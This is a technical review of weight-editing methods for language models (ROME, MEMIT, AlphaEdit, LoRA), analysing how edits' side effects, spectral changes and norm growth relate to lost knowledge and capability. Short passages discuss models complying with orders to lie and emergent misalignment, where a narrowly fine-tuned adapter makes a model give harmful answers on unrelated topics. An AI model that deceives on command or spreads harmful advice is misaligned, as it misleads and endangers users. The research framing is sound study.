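In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models less likely to follow harmful instructions, such as an order to lie. They compared how active each input to a matrix is when a prompt orders a false answer and when it orders a true one. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by this contrast, then rescaled the top 4% of weights in each attention and MLP matrix. This edit is not low-rank. Deleting the selected weights usually worked best.

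A bound supports the scoring rule. For each entry of a layer's output, the average change over a set of prompts is at most the strength of the edit times a sum over the rescaled weights, where each term is the weight's size times the activity of its input. If every chosen weight has an input that is sufficiently more active when the model is told to lie, the bound for truthful prompts is at most 0.37 times the bound for lying prompts. This compares two upper limits, so the actual changes need not have that ratio. Filling the 4% quota can bring in weights that don't meet the condition, which adds a further term.

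The whole argument holds the layer's inputs fixed. But the edit changes many layers, so the inputs to the later ones change too, as they do under MEMIT. With $X$ for the original inputs, one token per row, and $W'$ for the edited matrix, the full difference in the output is

$$(X+\Delta X)W'^{\top} - XW^{\top} = X(W'-W)^{\top} + \Delta X\,W'^{\top}$$

The bound covers $X(W'-W)^{\top}$ but not $\Delta X\,W'^{\top}$. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues state that it doesn't guarantee that the edited model keeps its logits, capabilities or ability to follow instructions, and they test these separately. A ROME edit has the same gap in every layer above the edited one, because the inputs to those layers change even though their matrices don't.

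In their tests, the edit raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of honest answers on one benchmark of orders to deceive from 31.0% to 87.7%. But it also lowered the model's compliance with legitimate requests for false statements, such as fiction and role-play, from 96.7% to 68.0%. Accuracy on known MMLU questions, asked with no order to lie, fell from 89.1% to 72.3%. They had accepted only settings that kept perplexity within 15% of the original, but this didn't prevent these losses either. To limit such losses in advance, the bound would have to control $\Delta X\,W'^{\top}$ through all the remaining layers, which with current methods again means multiplying worst-case constants.

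## Checking whether the bounds predict real side effects

Multiplying constants through the remaining layers gives no usable guarantee, but an evaluator could still use a number computed from the edit if it predicted which edits do the most damage. The obvious candidates are the length of $\Delta Wk$ on chosen prompts and the average squared change $\operatorname{tr}(\Delta W\,C\,\Delta W^{\top})$.

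Showing that a measure predicts damage requires choosing it, and any threshold, on one set of edits and then testing it on a separate set. The published tests are weaker. They compare a measure with the damage done by the same edits, and often both grow as more edits are made. In that case, the edit count would correlate with the damage about as well, and it requires no computation.

### The exact change and the facts a model loses

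*Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* (Takahashi, Kamoda et al., 2025) came closest to testing the change at the layer itself. The researchers invented 200 entities and 50 relations, linked them into artificial graphs, and trained small models with GPT-2's architecture only on three-token statements (subject, relation, object). The trained models got about 99% of all the facts right, so the researchers knew which facts each model had learned before ROME edited it.

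Some models learned a random graph, in which every link was equally likely, and others learned a hub graph, in which a few entities had very many links, as in real-world knowledge. For each edit, the researchers computed $m = \sigma v^{\top}k$, where $\sigma$ is the edit's singular value and $v$ is its input direction. The length of $\Delta Wk$ is exactly $|m|$.

| Model | Average $m$, facts with the same subject | Share of those facts kept | Average $m$, facts with the same relation |
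|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 6 layers | 19.2 | 57% | 3.8 |
| Random graph, 12 layers | 8.4 | 40% | 5.3 |
| Random graph, 24 layers | 7.3 | 36% | 5.7 |
| Hub graph, 6 layers | 6.4 | 48% | 3.1 |
| Hub graph, 12 layers | 5.8 | 25% | 3.8 |
| Hub graph, 24 layers | 5.9 | 17% | 4.7 |

Every model kept at least 99% of the facts that shared only the edited relation. So within a model, $m$ correctly identifies the more vulnerable kind of fact, but it does not predict which models lose more facts. The model with the largest change, 19.2, kept the most facts about the edited subject, and the model that kept the fewest had a change of only 5.9. In that model, a change of 4.7 left nearly every fact intact, while a change about a quarter larger coincided with the loss of five in six facts. A threshold on $m$ chosen in one of these models would therefore not work in another.

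Other facts about the edited subject are exposed to the edit because the subject comes first in the prompt, and a token's state in these models depends only on that token and the ones before it. Every prompt that uses the same name for the subject therefore gives the edited layer the same key at the end of the name, whichever relation follows. The edit shifts the layer's output there by the full $r$ for all of these facts, whatever the choice of $C$. The same holds in larger models for any two prompts that are identical up to the end of the subject's name. Whether the other facts survive depends on how the later layers process the change.

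Takahashi and colleagues also measured how far each edit moved the subject's hidden state at the edited layer, a distance close to $\|r\|$, and compared it with the drop in the model's accuracy. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rank the edits in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was about 0.3 in the three random-graph models and 0.64 and 0.71 in the two shallower hub-graph models. In the 24-layer hub-graph model it was −0.05, so the size of the edit did not predict the drop in accuracy there.

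The number of links a subject has was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.94 in the hub-graph models. Some of that correlation may arise simply because subjects with more links have more facts to break. An edit that breaks half the facts about its subject breaks twenty if the subject has forty facts and two if it has four, so overall accuracy falls further in the first case even though each fact was equally at risk.

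In the same experiments, the researchers measured the growth that Lipschitz constants limit by dividing the movement of the final hidden state by the movement of the subject's state at the edited layer. The average ratio was between 1.1 and 1.6 in the 6-layer models and between 3.2 and 4.3 in the 24-layer ones. These are toy models, but the growth is far below what a product of worst-case constants would usually allow. In every model the ratio was higher for facts that the edit broke, but it can't be used to predict which facts will break because computing it requires the edited model's output.

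In all six models, the broken facts had relations more similar to the edited relation than the unbroken facts did. This similarity can be measured before the edit, so it would be a sensible way to choose which prompts to test.

### Noise in the strongest directions of the weights

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* examines whether it matters where in the weight matrix a change lands. Its experiments use the MLP matrices of LLaMA3-8B and measure the "energy" of a group of singular components as the sum of their singular values, rather than the more usual sum of squares. A model rebuilt from only the strongest components, which held 5% of the energy, kept about 62.6% of its original performance on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

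That figure needs a baseline for random guessing, since several GLUE tasks have two possible answers. A model that scored 80% on such questions would keep 62.5% of its score by guessing at random.

The noise experiment is more informative. The researchers split the components into ten groups of equal energy and added random noise of the same Frobenius norm each time, acting only on one group's input directions. Noise on the groups holding the top 20% of the energy lowered GLUE scores sharply, while noise on the bottom 30% did little or nothing, so the Frobenius norm alone can't predict the damage.

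They then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds of 100 and tracked the dominant subspace, the components that hold the top 10% of the energy. By the last round, the leading directions were nearly perpendicular to where they had started, and the model had lost almost all its abilities. GLUE scores and the success of the edits fell rapidly after round 10, but the similarity between the old and new dominant subspaces dropped sharply only after about round 15, so an evaluator watching that similarity would have learned of the damage late. The individual directions turned more gradually and might give an earlier sign, although a singular direction can turn a long way without much change in any output.

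Removing the dominant directions from each edit, as the paper's own method REVIVE does, prevents most of the collapse. But like PRUNE, it also keeps the total change much smaller, so we can't tell whether direction or size was responsible.

### Distortion in the weakest directions of the activations

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, locate the fragility at the opposite end of a spectrum, and in a different object. They decompose the activations, not the weights. From 100,000 samples of web text they collect a layer's output vectors, subtract the mean, and find the principal directions $u_k$ with singular values $\sigma_k$. Along $u_k$ the activations have a typical size of $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. If an edit changes the activation by $\Delta h$, its relative change in that direction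 is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|u_k^{\top}\Delta h|}{\sigma_k}$$

A change of 0.1 gives $R_k = 0.01$ in a direction where activations typically have size 10, but $R_k = 1$ where they typically have size 0.1. Ren and colleagues argue that activations suffer from "dimensional collapse", with some directions so weak that any edit overwhelms them. They add that this claim is about relative fragility and does not assume that the weak directions carry anything important.

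The evidence for collapse is mixed. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is 57 million times the smallest, but a ratio that extreme is at the level of rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. The effective rank, which estimates how many directions carry the variation, is 3,249 out of 4,096 in the same layer. Only the last layer, where it falls to 1,023, looks collapsed in the ordinary sense.

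Ren and colleagues took the median of $R_k$ over directions, averaged these medians over the edited layers, and correlated the result with test scores at successive points in a sequence of edits.

| Score | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | −0.86 | −0.96 | −0.20 |
| Generalisation | −0.86 | −0.42 | 0.64 |
| Locality | −0.91 | −0.73 | 0.03 |

For ROME, all three correlations are statistically significant. For MEMIT, the correlation with generalisation is not significant, and for AlphaEdit none of the three is. The reported p-values imply that each correlation was computed from about nine data points. For ROME, the number of edits would presumably correlate about as strongly. Ren and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit differs because its projection keeps edits away from existing knowledge. That explanation is doubtful if the projection is close to the identity, as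 *FisherEdit* found it to be at the default threshold.

There may also be a problem with the measurement. After a single edit, the reported $R_k$ exceeds 1 in over 99.9% of directions, in every layer listed from 5 to 30, for all three methods. In layer 30, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all have the same average length of $\Delta h$ (9.00) and the same maximum (23.10). In layer 31, the average drops to 0.53 for ROME, 0.03 for MEMIT and 0.05 for AlphaEdit. Three different edits seem unlikely to have identical effects in one layer and almost none in the next.

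The size of $R_k$ suggests that the "before" and "after" activations came from unrelated pieces of text. If they did, and if activations were normally distributed, the expected value of $R_k$ would be $2/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 1.13$ in every direction, whatever the edit did. In layer 15 under AlphaEdit, $R_k$ averages 20.9 over 4,096 directions, for a total of about 85,600. One direction accounts for 81,100 of that, so the rest average about 1.1.

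The paper's figures on the stability of the principal directions also fit this. On a scale where 1 means full alignment with the original, the leading 2,000 directions score 0.003 after one AlphaEdit edit, 0.940 after two, 0.002 after four and 0.872 after five. Later edits shouldn't restore directions that earlier ones destroyed, but using different text samples for different measurements could produce such jumps.

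None of this proves a mismatch. Even with one, the correlations for ROME and MEMIT could be real, because activations that grow as a model breaks down would raise $R_k$ even when the texts differ. AlphaEdit keeps the model working for longer, so its $R_k$ would stay near 1.1 and vary mostly by chance, which would explain why it shows no correlation.

### What the covariance-weighted change would have predicted

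The two spectral accounts are less contradictory than they sound, because the noise experiment concerns directions of the weights and absolute losses in test scores, whereas $R_k$ concerns directions of the activations and change relative to their usual size. The average squared change $\operatorname{tr}(\Delta W\,C\,\Delta W^{\top})$ might account for both, but neither paper computes it, so we can only infer from the formulas whether it does.

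Take the noise on input directions first. If a group contains $m$ directions $v_j$ and the noise has Frobenius norm $\varepsilon$, then the expected average squared change is

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{m}\sum_{j \in \text{group}} v_j^{\top} C\, v_j$$

The quantity $v_j^{\top}Cv_j$ is the average squared size of ordinary keys along $v_j$. The formula therefore predicts more damage from noise on the dominant directions if and only if ordinary keys are larger along them. That seems likely, since training is unlikely to produce strong responses to inputs that never occur. Anyone with the model can check this with one matrix product.

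A companion experiment in the same paper put the noise on groups of output directions $u_i$ and let it act on all 4,096 input directions that the matrix responds to. Here the formula gives

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4096}\,\mathbb{E}\|k_{\text{row}}\|^2$$

where $k_{\text{row}}$ is the part of the key that lies in the row space of $W$. The group doesn't appear in the expression, so the average squared change is the same whichever output directions receive the noise. Yet the experiment again found much larger losses for the dominant group. The covariance-weighted change would have missed this difference completely, because it counts how far the output moves and ignores which way.

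$R_k$ does account for the output direction, but it seems to weight it the wrong way round. It treats a change in a weak direction as worse, whereas the noise did more harm in strong directions. This comparison is exact only if ordinary keys have mean zero and use all input directions equally, because the principal directions of the outputs are then the left singular vectors of $W$. Real keys don't satisfy that condition. Adding noise of equal size to the strong and weak principal directions of the activations themselves would show whether the weighting is wrong.

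A better candidate would weight output directions by how strongly the rest of the model responds to them. With $J$ again for the Jacobian, and $M$ for the average of $J^{\top}J$ over ordinary text, that gives

$$\operatorname{tr}\left(M\,\Delta W\,C\,\Delta W^{\top}\right)$$

It is still a first-order estimate and treats the Jacobian as unrelated to the key. But it would distinguish between output directions, which the noise experiment shows is necessary.

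### Damage that locality scores don't register

Any test of a predictor also depends on how accurately the evaluation measures damage. Gu and colleagues describe an edit to a LLaMA model that changed the basketball player Klay Thompson's team. The edit scored perfectly on both edit success and locality, but when asked whether Stephen Curry had ever changed teams, the edited model answered that he had won championships with the Golden State Warriors and then with the Toronto Raptors. Standard scoring often checks only the first token of an answer, so it misses errors that appear a few words later.

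Their alternative is to measure how much a model's answers vary. They ask each question in several equivalent wordings and sample several answers to each. One component of the uncertainty $U$ is the variation between repeated answers to the same wording, and the other is the variation in meaning between wordings. The total is the average of the two, and the effect of an edit is

$$\Delta U = \frac{U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}}{U_{\text{before}}}$$

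Single edits with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit raised uncertainty by between 12% and 86% across all the combinations of model and dataset tested. On LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit raised it less than the other two on all three datasets. This would be consistent with AlphaEdit's tighter cap on the length of the edit, but on Qwen2.5-7B the three methods raised uncertainty by almost the same amount. The paper doesn't correlate $\Delta U$ with the size of individual edits, so it leaves open whether a bound could have predicted the increases.

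Human judges checked the measure on only 20 main questions and their neighbours, scoring answers from 0 to 5. Gu and colleagues conclude that the methods with lower scores also had larger $\Delta U$, but the averages don't fully support this.

| Method | Locality | Human score before | Human score after | Drop | $\Delta U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 3.75 | 3.32 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
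| MEMIT | 81.6% | 3.77 | 3.08 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| ROME | 84.1% | 2.78 | 2.18 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Measured by the drop in score, MEMIT did the most harm and ROME the second most, which isn't the order that $\Delta U$ gives. ROME had the lowest score after editing, but it also had by far the lowest before editing.

Uncertainty can also grow when the weights don't change. Gu and colleagues list IKE among the methods that update parameters, but IKE puts the new fact into the prompt and leaves the weights alone. Its $\Delta W$ is zero, and so is every bound in terms of $\Delta W$, yet uncertainty rose by between 16% and 79% on LLaMA3-8B. Some of the instability after a weight edit may therefore come from conflict between the new fact and everything else the model has learned, which no choice of $\Delta W$ would remove. $\Delta U$ is a useful addition to locality because it detects answers that go wrong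 late, but it doesn't measure only how far an edit disturbed other computations.

### Intruder dimensions in fine-tuned models

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) intervened on the suspected cause of the damage from LoRA adapters. They compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. They call a leading singular vector of the tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every original singular vector is below a threshold. LLaMA2-7B models tuned with adapters of rank up to at least 256 had intruder dimensions among their top ten singular vectors. Models tuned by changing all weights almost never did.

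A high threshold can produce false alarms. When a tiny edit mixes two directions with nearly equal singular values, each new direction can have a cosine of about 0.71 with both old ones, so a threshold of 0.8 would count it as an intruder. Full fine-tuning produced almost no intruders at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9, which suggests that such false alarms are rare among the top ten directions.

The number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting in RoBERTa, a small language model. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained the model at several learning rates and, after each pass through the data, measured forgetting as its loss on text like that used in pretraining. In LLaMA2-7B, where forgetting meant lower scores on unrelated reasoning tests, the correlation was 0.59. Accuracy on the new task had no significant relation to the number of intruders in either model. Longer training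 and higher learning rates probably also enlarge the whole update, so these correlations don't show that counting intruders predicts forgetting better than computing the update's norm.

To test for a cause, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest intruder in each matrix and shrank it:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \Delta W - (1-\lambda)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ leaves the intruder unchanged, and $\lambda = 0$ removes it. In a LLaMA2-7B model tuned on mathematics, $\lambda = 0.3$ undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by 0.1%. Enlarging the intruders increased forgetting. So did shrinking an original singular component of similar strength, which served as a control.

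This is good evidence that the intruders do harm and that the new task hardly needs them at full strength. It doesn't show that they do harm because they are new directions. Shrinking an intruder also brings the matrix closer to the original, whereas shrinking an original component takes it further away, so the size of the change alone could explain both results. The missing control is to remove an equal amount of the update in directions that aren't intruders.

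The number of intruders also doesn't reliably predict forgetting across different kinds of training. Full fine-tuning produced almost none, yet it usually caused more forgetting than LoRA did. A low count can help someone choose between two adapters that perform equally well, as Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't guarantee that a model has forgotten little.

### Emergent misalignment from a rank-one adapter

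Larger weight changes tend to cause more forgetting, but emergent misalignment is harder to relate to the size of the change. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful examples, such as risky financial advice, also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the effect is, using a 2025 setup in which a single rank-one adapter was enough to produce it.

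Like any low-rank edit, this adapter can still be large. LoRA normally multiplies $BA$ by $\alpha/r$, where $r$ here is the rank. The rank-one adapter in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, has $\alpha = 256$, so the factor is 256. The paper also trains rank-32 adapters throughout the model with $\alpha = 64$, for which the factor would be 2. The norm of the final edit also depends on the trained matrices.

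Even an exact norm would not identify the problem. Take two adapters that respond to the same input direction but push the output in different directions of equal length:

$$\Delta W = r a^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W' = r' a^{\top}, \qquad \|r\| = \|r'\|$$

Two edits can have the same spectral norm, Frobenius norm and average squared change, and move the layer's output by the same distance for every possible key, including one that an attacker designs. Yet one could make the model reckless and the other could make it more cautious, for example if one edit is the negative of the other. Any predictor based only on the size of the change at the layer gives both edits the same prediction.

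The algebra does help to explain how such a simple change can have such broad effects. If $a$ has a large inner product with the average key $\bar k$, then the adapter pushes nearly every token the same way along $r$, whatever the text is about. The share of the average squared change that comes from this common push is

$$\frac{(a^{\top}\bar k)^2}{a^{\top}C\,a}$$

A share near 1 means the adapter acts almost like a constant vector added to every token, and a share near 0 means its effect differs from one token to the next. Evaluators could compute the share before running any tests. A high share would indicate that an adapter acts broadly, but not whether the behaviour it spreads is harmful.

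The dataset in *An Emergent Mirage* pairs risky advice with sound advice, so one could train an adapter on each kind, rescale both adapters to the same average squared change, and compare the two models on unrelated questions. If only the model trained on risky advice gave harmful answers, the difference would have to come from the direction of the change, and a limit on its size would not distinguish the two adapters.

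## Working out how edits add up

Few models that receive one edit receive only one. After $n$ edits to the same matrix, the total change is

$$S_n = \Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2 + \dots + \Delta W_n$$

The calculations for a single edit at its own layer also apply to $S_n$, the total change after $n$ edits. The output for a key $k$ changes by $S_n k$, and the average squared change over ordinary text is $\operatorname{tr}(S_n\,C\,S_n^{\top})$. If the original matrix was kept, subtracting it from the edited matrix gives $S_n$. Predicting $S_n$ before making the edits requires knowing how its size grows with $n$, which depends on the directions of the edits and on whether earlier edits make later ones larger.

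### Aligned and orthogonal edits

Write $\langle A, B\rangle$ for the sum of the products of matching entries of two matrices. Then

$$\|S_n\|_F^2 = \sum_j \|\Delta W_j\|_F^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}\langle \Delta W_i, \Delta W_j\rangle$$

Suppose every edit has norm $\delta$ and the average cosine between two edits is $c$. The total is then

$$\|S_n\|_F = \delta\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\,c}$$

If all the edits point the same way, $c = 1$ and the norm is $n\delta$. If they are mutually orthogonal, $c = 0$ and the norm is $\sqrt{n}\,\delta$. After 10,000 edits, the total is 10,000 times the size of one edit in the first case and 100 times in the second.

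Even a slight overlap between edits eventually turns square-root growth into linear growth. With $c = 0.01$, the total is $14\delta$ instead of $10\delta$ after 100 edits, and about $1{,}005\delta$ instead of $100\delta$ after 10,000. Growth changes from square-root to linear at around $1/c$ edits, so a short trial run can't rule out linear growth later.

The cosine between two rank-one edits $r_1a_1^{\top}$ and $r_2a_2^{\top}$ is the cosine between $r_1$ and $r_2$ times the cosine between $a_1$ and $a_2$. The edits are therefore orthogonal if either pair of vectors is perpendicular. Editing a model to place a hundred museums in Rome probably produces similar output changes, but the total edit still grows slowly if the museums' keys give nearly perpendicular input directions.

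The spectral norm can grow even more slowly. If the edits are perpendicular on both sides, their norms are the singular values of $S_n$, so the spectral norm, which is the largest of these, stays at $\delta$ however many edits there are. It grows as $\sqrt{n}$ when the edits share one side and are perpendicular on the other, for example when they all push the output along the same direction $r$.

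Ma and colleagues illustrate the aligned case with $N$ edits that all make "Biden" the answer to the same question about the president. If each edit adds the same matrix, the largest singular value of the sum is $N$ times that of one edit. This holds if every edit is computed from the original model, but not if each is computed from the model left by the previous edit. After the first edit the matrix already returns the target value, so the missing amount $v_{\text{new}} - Wk^{\ast}$ is zero and the second edit changes nothing. Linear growth in a real sequence requires different edits that push in similar directions, or targets that keep changing.

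### Singular values of the summed edits

In the LLaMA-2 7B experiments that tracked the condition number, Ma and colleagues also measured the largest singular value of $S_n$. The table compares MEMIT's values with square-root growth and MEND's with linear growth, each extrapolated from the method's value at 10 edits.

| Edits | ROME | MEMIT | Square-root growth | MEND | Linear growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
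| 10 | 7.25 | 7.46 | 7.46 | 14.08 | 14.08 |
| 50 | 11.38 | 15.63 | 16.68 | 75.53 | 70.40 |
| 100 | 15.62 | 23.39 | 23.59 | 127.89 | 140.80 |
| 200 | 57.61 | 935 | 33.36 | 191.04 | 281.60 |

For the first 100 edits, MEMIT stays within about 7% of the square-root law, but by 200 edits it is 28 times above the law's value. A curve fitted to the first three measurements would not have predicted this jump.

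The norm rose from 23.39 to 935 over the second hundred edits. By the triangle inequality, those edits must have had an average spectral norm of at least 9.1, which is more than the norm of the sum of the first ten edits. So unless the early edits largely cancelled each other out, the later edits must have been larger individually, and alignment alone can't explain the increase.

With ROME, growth is slower than a square root up to 100 edits and then speeds up too, but the inequality requires an average norm of only 0.42 in the second hundred edits, so better alignment among edits of ordinary size could explain the speedup. With MEND, growth is nearly linear at first and slower afterwards. One possible reason is that MEND's editing network is trained in advance and tends to turn different gradients into similar updates, though the singular values alone can't confirm this.

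Four measurements per method from a single layer can't establish a precise law. MEMIT's growth doesn't fit a single exponential, because its norm rose by an average of 0.8% per edit between 50 and 100 edits and 3.8% per edit between 100 and 200. Logging each edit's norm and its cosine with the running total would show whether the size of the edits or their alignment caused the faster growth.

### How earlier edits enlarge later ones

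In the norm-anchor paper, Liu and colleagues derive an exact formula for how one edit changes the size of the matrix. Take the simplest editor, which ignores the key covariance (that is, $C = I$), so that the $n$-th update is

$$\Delta W_n = \frac{(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})\,k^{\top}}{\|k\|^2}, \qquad v_{\text{old}} = W_{n-1}k$$

Expanding the square gives

$$\|W_n\|_F^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|_F^2 + 2\langle W_{n-1}, \Delta W_n\rangle + \|\Delta W_n\|_F^2$$

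The middle term equals $2\,v_{\text{old}}^{\top}(v_{\text{new}}-v_{\text{old}})/\|k\|^2$ and the last one equals $\|v_{\text{new}}-v_{\text{old}}\|^2/\|k\|^2$. Adding them leaves

$$\|W_n\|_F^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|_F^2 + \frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

The norm of the matrix grows if the new value is longer than the old one and shrinks if it is shorter. The direction of the new value doesn't affect the norm. For instance, let $W$ be the 2 by 2 identity and let an edit change the output for $(1,0)$ from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. The norm of $W$ is $\sqrt2$ both before and after the edit, although the output has moved by 1.41. A stable norm therefore doesn't prove that the edits did nothing else.

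For an editor that does use $C$, the paper shows that the same formula holds once $W$ is replaced by $WC^{1/2}$ and $k$ by $C^{-1/2}k$. The squared norm of $WC^{1/2}$ is the average squared length of the layer's output on ordinary text, so the formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\|W_n k\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|W_{n-1}k\|^2 + \frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{k^{\ast\top}C^{-1}k^{\ast}}$$

The denominator measures how unusual the edited key is, and the same quantity determines the average damage of a single ROME edit. MEMIT's updates fall short of their targets, so for MEMIT $v_{\text{new}}$ has to be the value the edit actually reaches.

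The old values grow with the weights simply because $v_{\text{old}} = W_{n-1}k$. For the new values, write $v_{\text{new}} = v_{\text{old}} + \delta$, where $\delta$ is now the correction found by the search. Then

$$\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2 = 2\,v_{\text{old}}^{\top}\delta + \|\delta\|^2$$

If the corrections stayed the same length and perpendicular to the old values, each edit would add about the same amount to the squared norm, so the norm would grow no faster than the square root of the number of edits. The norm can grow exponentially only if the corrections also get longer.

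Normalisation in later layers is a likely reason that corrections grow as edits accumulate. Once earlier edits have doubled the length of the hidden state, a correction must be twice as long to have the same effect after normalisation. MEMIT's cap on the correction doesn't prevent this growth, because the cap is a fraction of the current state's length and rises with it.

Liu and colleagues checked the relation empirically. At several checkpoints they compared the average squared lengths of the old and new values with $\|W\|_F^2$. Both rose roughly in a straight line, and the slope $s_{\text{new}}$ was steeper than $s_{\text{old}}$. The length of the keys hardly changed, which is what one would expect, since edits to a layer don't affect the keys that reach it. With $K$ for the average of $1/\|k\|^2$, the formula then gives

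$$\mathbb{E}\|W_n\|_F^2 \approx R\;\mathbb{E}\|W_{n-1}\|_F^2 + \text{constant}, \qquad R = 1 + K(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})$$

Since $R$ is greater than 1, this is compound growth. Ignore the constant and suppose that each edit adds 1% to the squared norm. After 100 edits the norm is only 1.6 times what it was. After 500 it is 12 times, and after 1,000 it is

$$\sqrt{1.01^{1000}} \approx 145$$

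times. The last 100 of those edits contribute more than a third of the total. Extending the first 100 edits in a straight line would have predicted a factor of about 7.

The lemma is exact, but the exponential law depends on fitted lines and holds only as long as those fits do. The evidence for the loop itself is fairly good. During MEMIT editing of Llama-3 and GPT-J, the logarithm of the norm rose almost linearly. Liu and colleagues also tested the suspected cause by rescaling every solved value to a fixed length (norm anchoring), which removed most of the growth under all four editors they tried.

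They also changed the order of the edits. If edits simply added up, their order wouldn't affect the total, but under feedback a large early edit enlarges every later one. After 300 edits on Llama-3, MEMIT's combined editing score was 51.5 when the facts that needed the largest updates came first, and 84.9 when those that needed the smallest came first. The two runs had made different edits by that point, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. But with anchoring the two scores were 90.9 and 90.8, which suggests that neither set of facts was much harder to store than the other and that the length of the values made the difference.

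### Which vectors inflate?

Gu and colleagues report a similar inflation in what they call the "right vector" of each edit. In their notation, $\Delta W = UV^{\top}$, the right vectors are the columns of $V$, on the input side. But they can't have measured input vectors, because they obtain the vector by backpropagating through an editing objective and then limiting its length, which is how ROME and MEMIT find the target value on the output side. ROME's input vector is $C^{-1}k^{\ast}$, up to a scale factor, and needs no search.

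The measurements also support this. For single edits with a cap factor of 4, the average length was 23.18 under MEMIT and 23.13 under AlphaEdit. With a factor of 0.75, the averages were 6.89 and 6.88. AlphaEdit uses the same search as MEMIT but projects the input side, so the lengths would probably have differed more if they were those of an input vector.

The damage scales directly with the length of the requested output change. The length of an input vector means nothing on its own, because doubling $V$ and halving $U$ leaves the edit unchanged.

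ROME's averages, 2.76 and 0.51, have a ratio of 5.4, close to the 5.3 ratio of the two cap factors. ROME's search therefore seems to reach the cap on nearly every edit, so the cap largely determines the edit's size. If the cap scales with the model's current activations, any growth in those activations makes the next edit larger.

In sequential runs, the vectors lengthened under all three methods. The tighter cap slowed the growth at first but didn't stop it, and under MEMIT the average length eventually far exceeded 64, the typical length of a healthy activation in these models. Like the norm-anchor paper, Gu and colleagues attribute the growth to each search starting from activations that earlier edits have already enlarged.

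They also argue geometrically that in a high-dimensional space, adding almost any vector to another gives a sum longer than the original. For an activation with 4,096 entries, adding a random vector three quarters as long gives a shorter sum only if the cosine between the two is below −0.375, which is 24 standard deviations below the average. But a search doesn't choose its direction at random, so the argument shows only that growth is likely.

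ROME's vectors grew the least. A simple explanation is that they start out about eight times shorter than MEMIT's and that ROME changes only one layer. Gu and colleagues suggest instead that it is because ROME doesn't save previous edits, but every method leaves earlier edits in the weights during a sequential run.

### GPT-J over 10,000 edits

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* reports the norm of GPT-J's layer 3 matrix every 2,000 edits during a run of 10,000 MEMIT edits from CounterFact.

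| Edits | Norm of the matrix | Average rise per edit since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.51 | |
| 2,000 | 5,590.36 | 2.74 |
| 4,000 | 8,649.95 | 1.53 |
| 6,000 | 13,012.32 | 2.18 |
| 8,000 | 13,871.72 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 20,946.66 | 3.54 |

The norm rose almost 200-fold, which is too much for square-root growth with edits of modest size. If the edits had been mutually orthogonal and equally large, each would have needed a norm of about 208, twice that of the original matrix.

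The series doesn't fit a steady exponential either. The norm grew 53-fold in the first 2,000 edits and less than 4-fold in the next 8,000. From 2,000 edits on, the growth is closer to linear, with uneven steps. The norm may well have compounded within the first 2,000 edits, where this series has no measurements. In the norm-anchor paper, MEMIT's editing score on GPT-J had fallen below the paper's collapse threshold by 1,600 edits, so most of the table may describe a model that was no longer usable.

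The same experiment tracked the sum of the absolute values of the entries, which rose only 5.7-fold, from 688,000 to 3.92 million. If all entries had grown in proportion, the sum would have risen about 200-fold, as the norm did. Dividing the sum by the norm and squaring the result gives an effective number of entries that carry the norm. This number fell from about 42 million to about 35,000, out of 67 million. Two full rows of the matrix would hold nearly that many, so the growth may be confined to very few output or input coordinates. Whether ordinary text is affected depends on how strongly its keys use the inputs involved, which neither the sum nor the norm measures.

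### Linear, logarithmic and constant bounds

In their paper on sequential locate-then-edit methods, Liu and colleagues study how fast the weights can grow in the worst case under three kinds of editor. All three divide by a matrix built from keys, but they treat earlier edits differently.

An editor that ignores past edits applies the MEMIT formula afresh each time:

$$\Delta W_n = r_n k_n^{\top}\left(k_nk_n^{\top} + K_0K_0^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

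Here $K_0$ holds the sampled keys from ordinary text. An editor that regularises past edits adds the keys of all earlier edits inside the bracket, which penalises a new edit for disturbing old ones. A batch-equivalent editor also corrects its earlier updates, so that after every step the matrix is the same as if all the edits so far had been made in one batch.

Let $r_{\max}$ and $k_{\max}$ be upper bounds on the lengths of the residuals $r_n$ and the keys $k_n$, and let $\mu$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^{\top}$. Suppose every eigenvalue of the average of $kk^{\top}$ is at least some $\alpha > 0$, so the keys vary by at least $\alpha$ in every direction. The theorem then bounds the total change as follows.

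| Editor | Limit on $\lVert S_n\rVert_F$ | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores past edits | $n\,r_{\max}/(2\sqrt{\mu})$ | linear |
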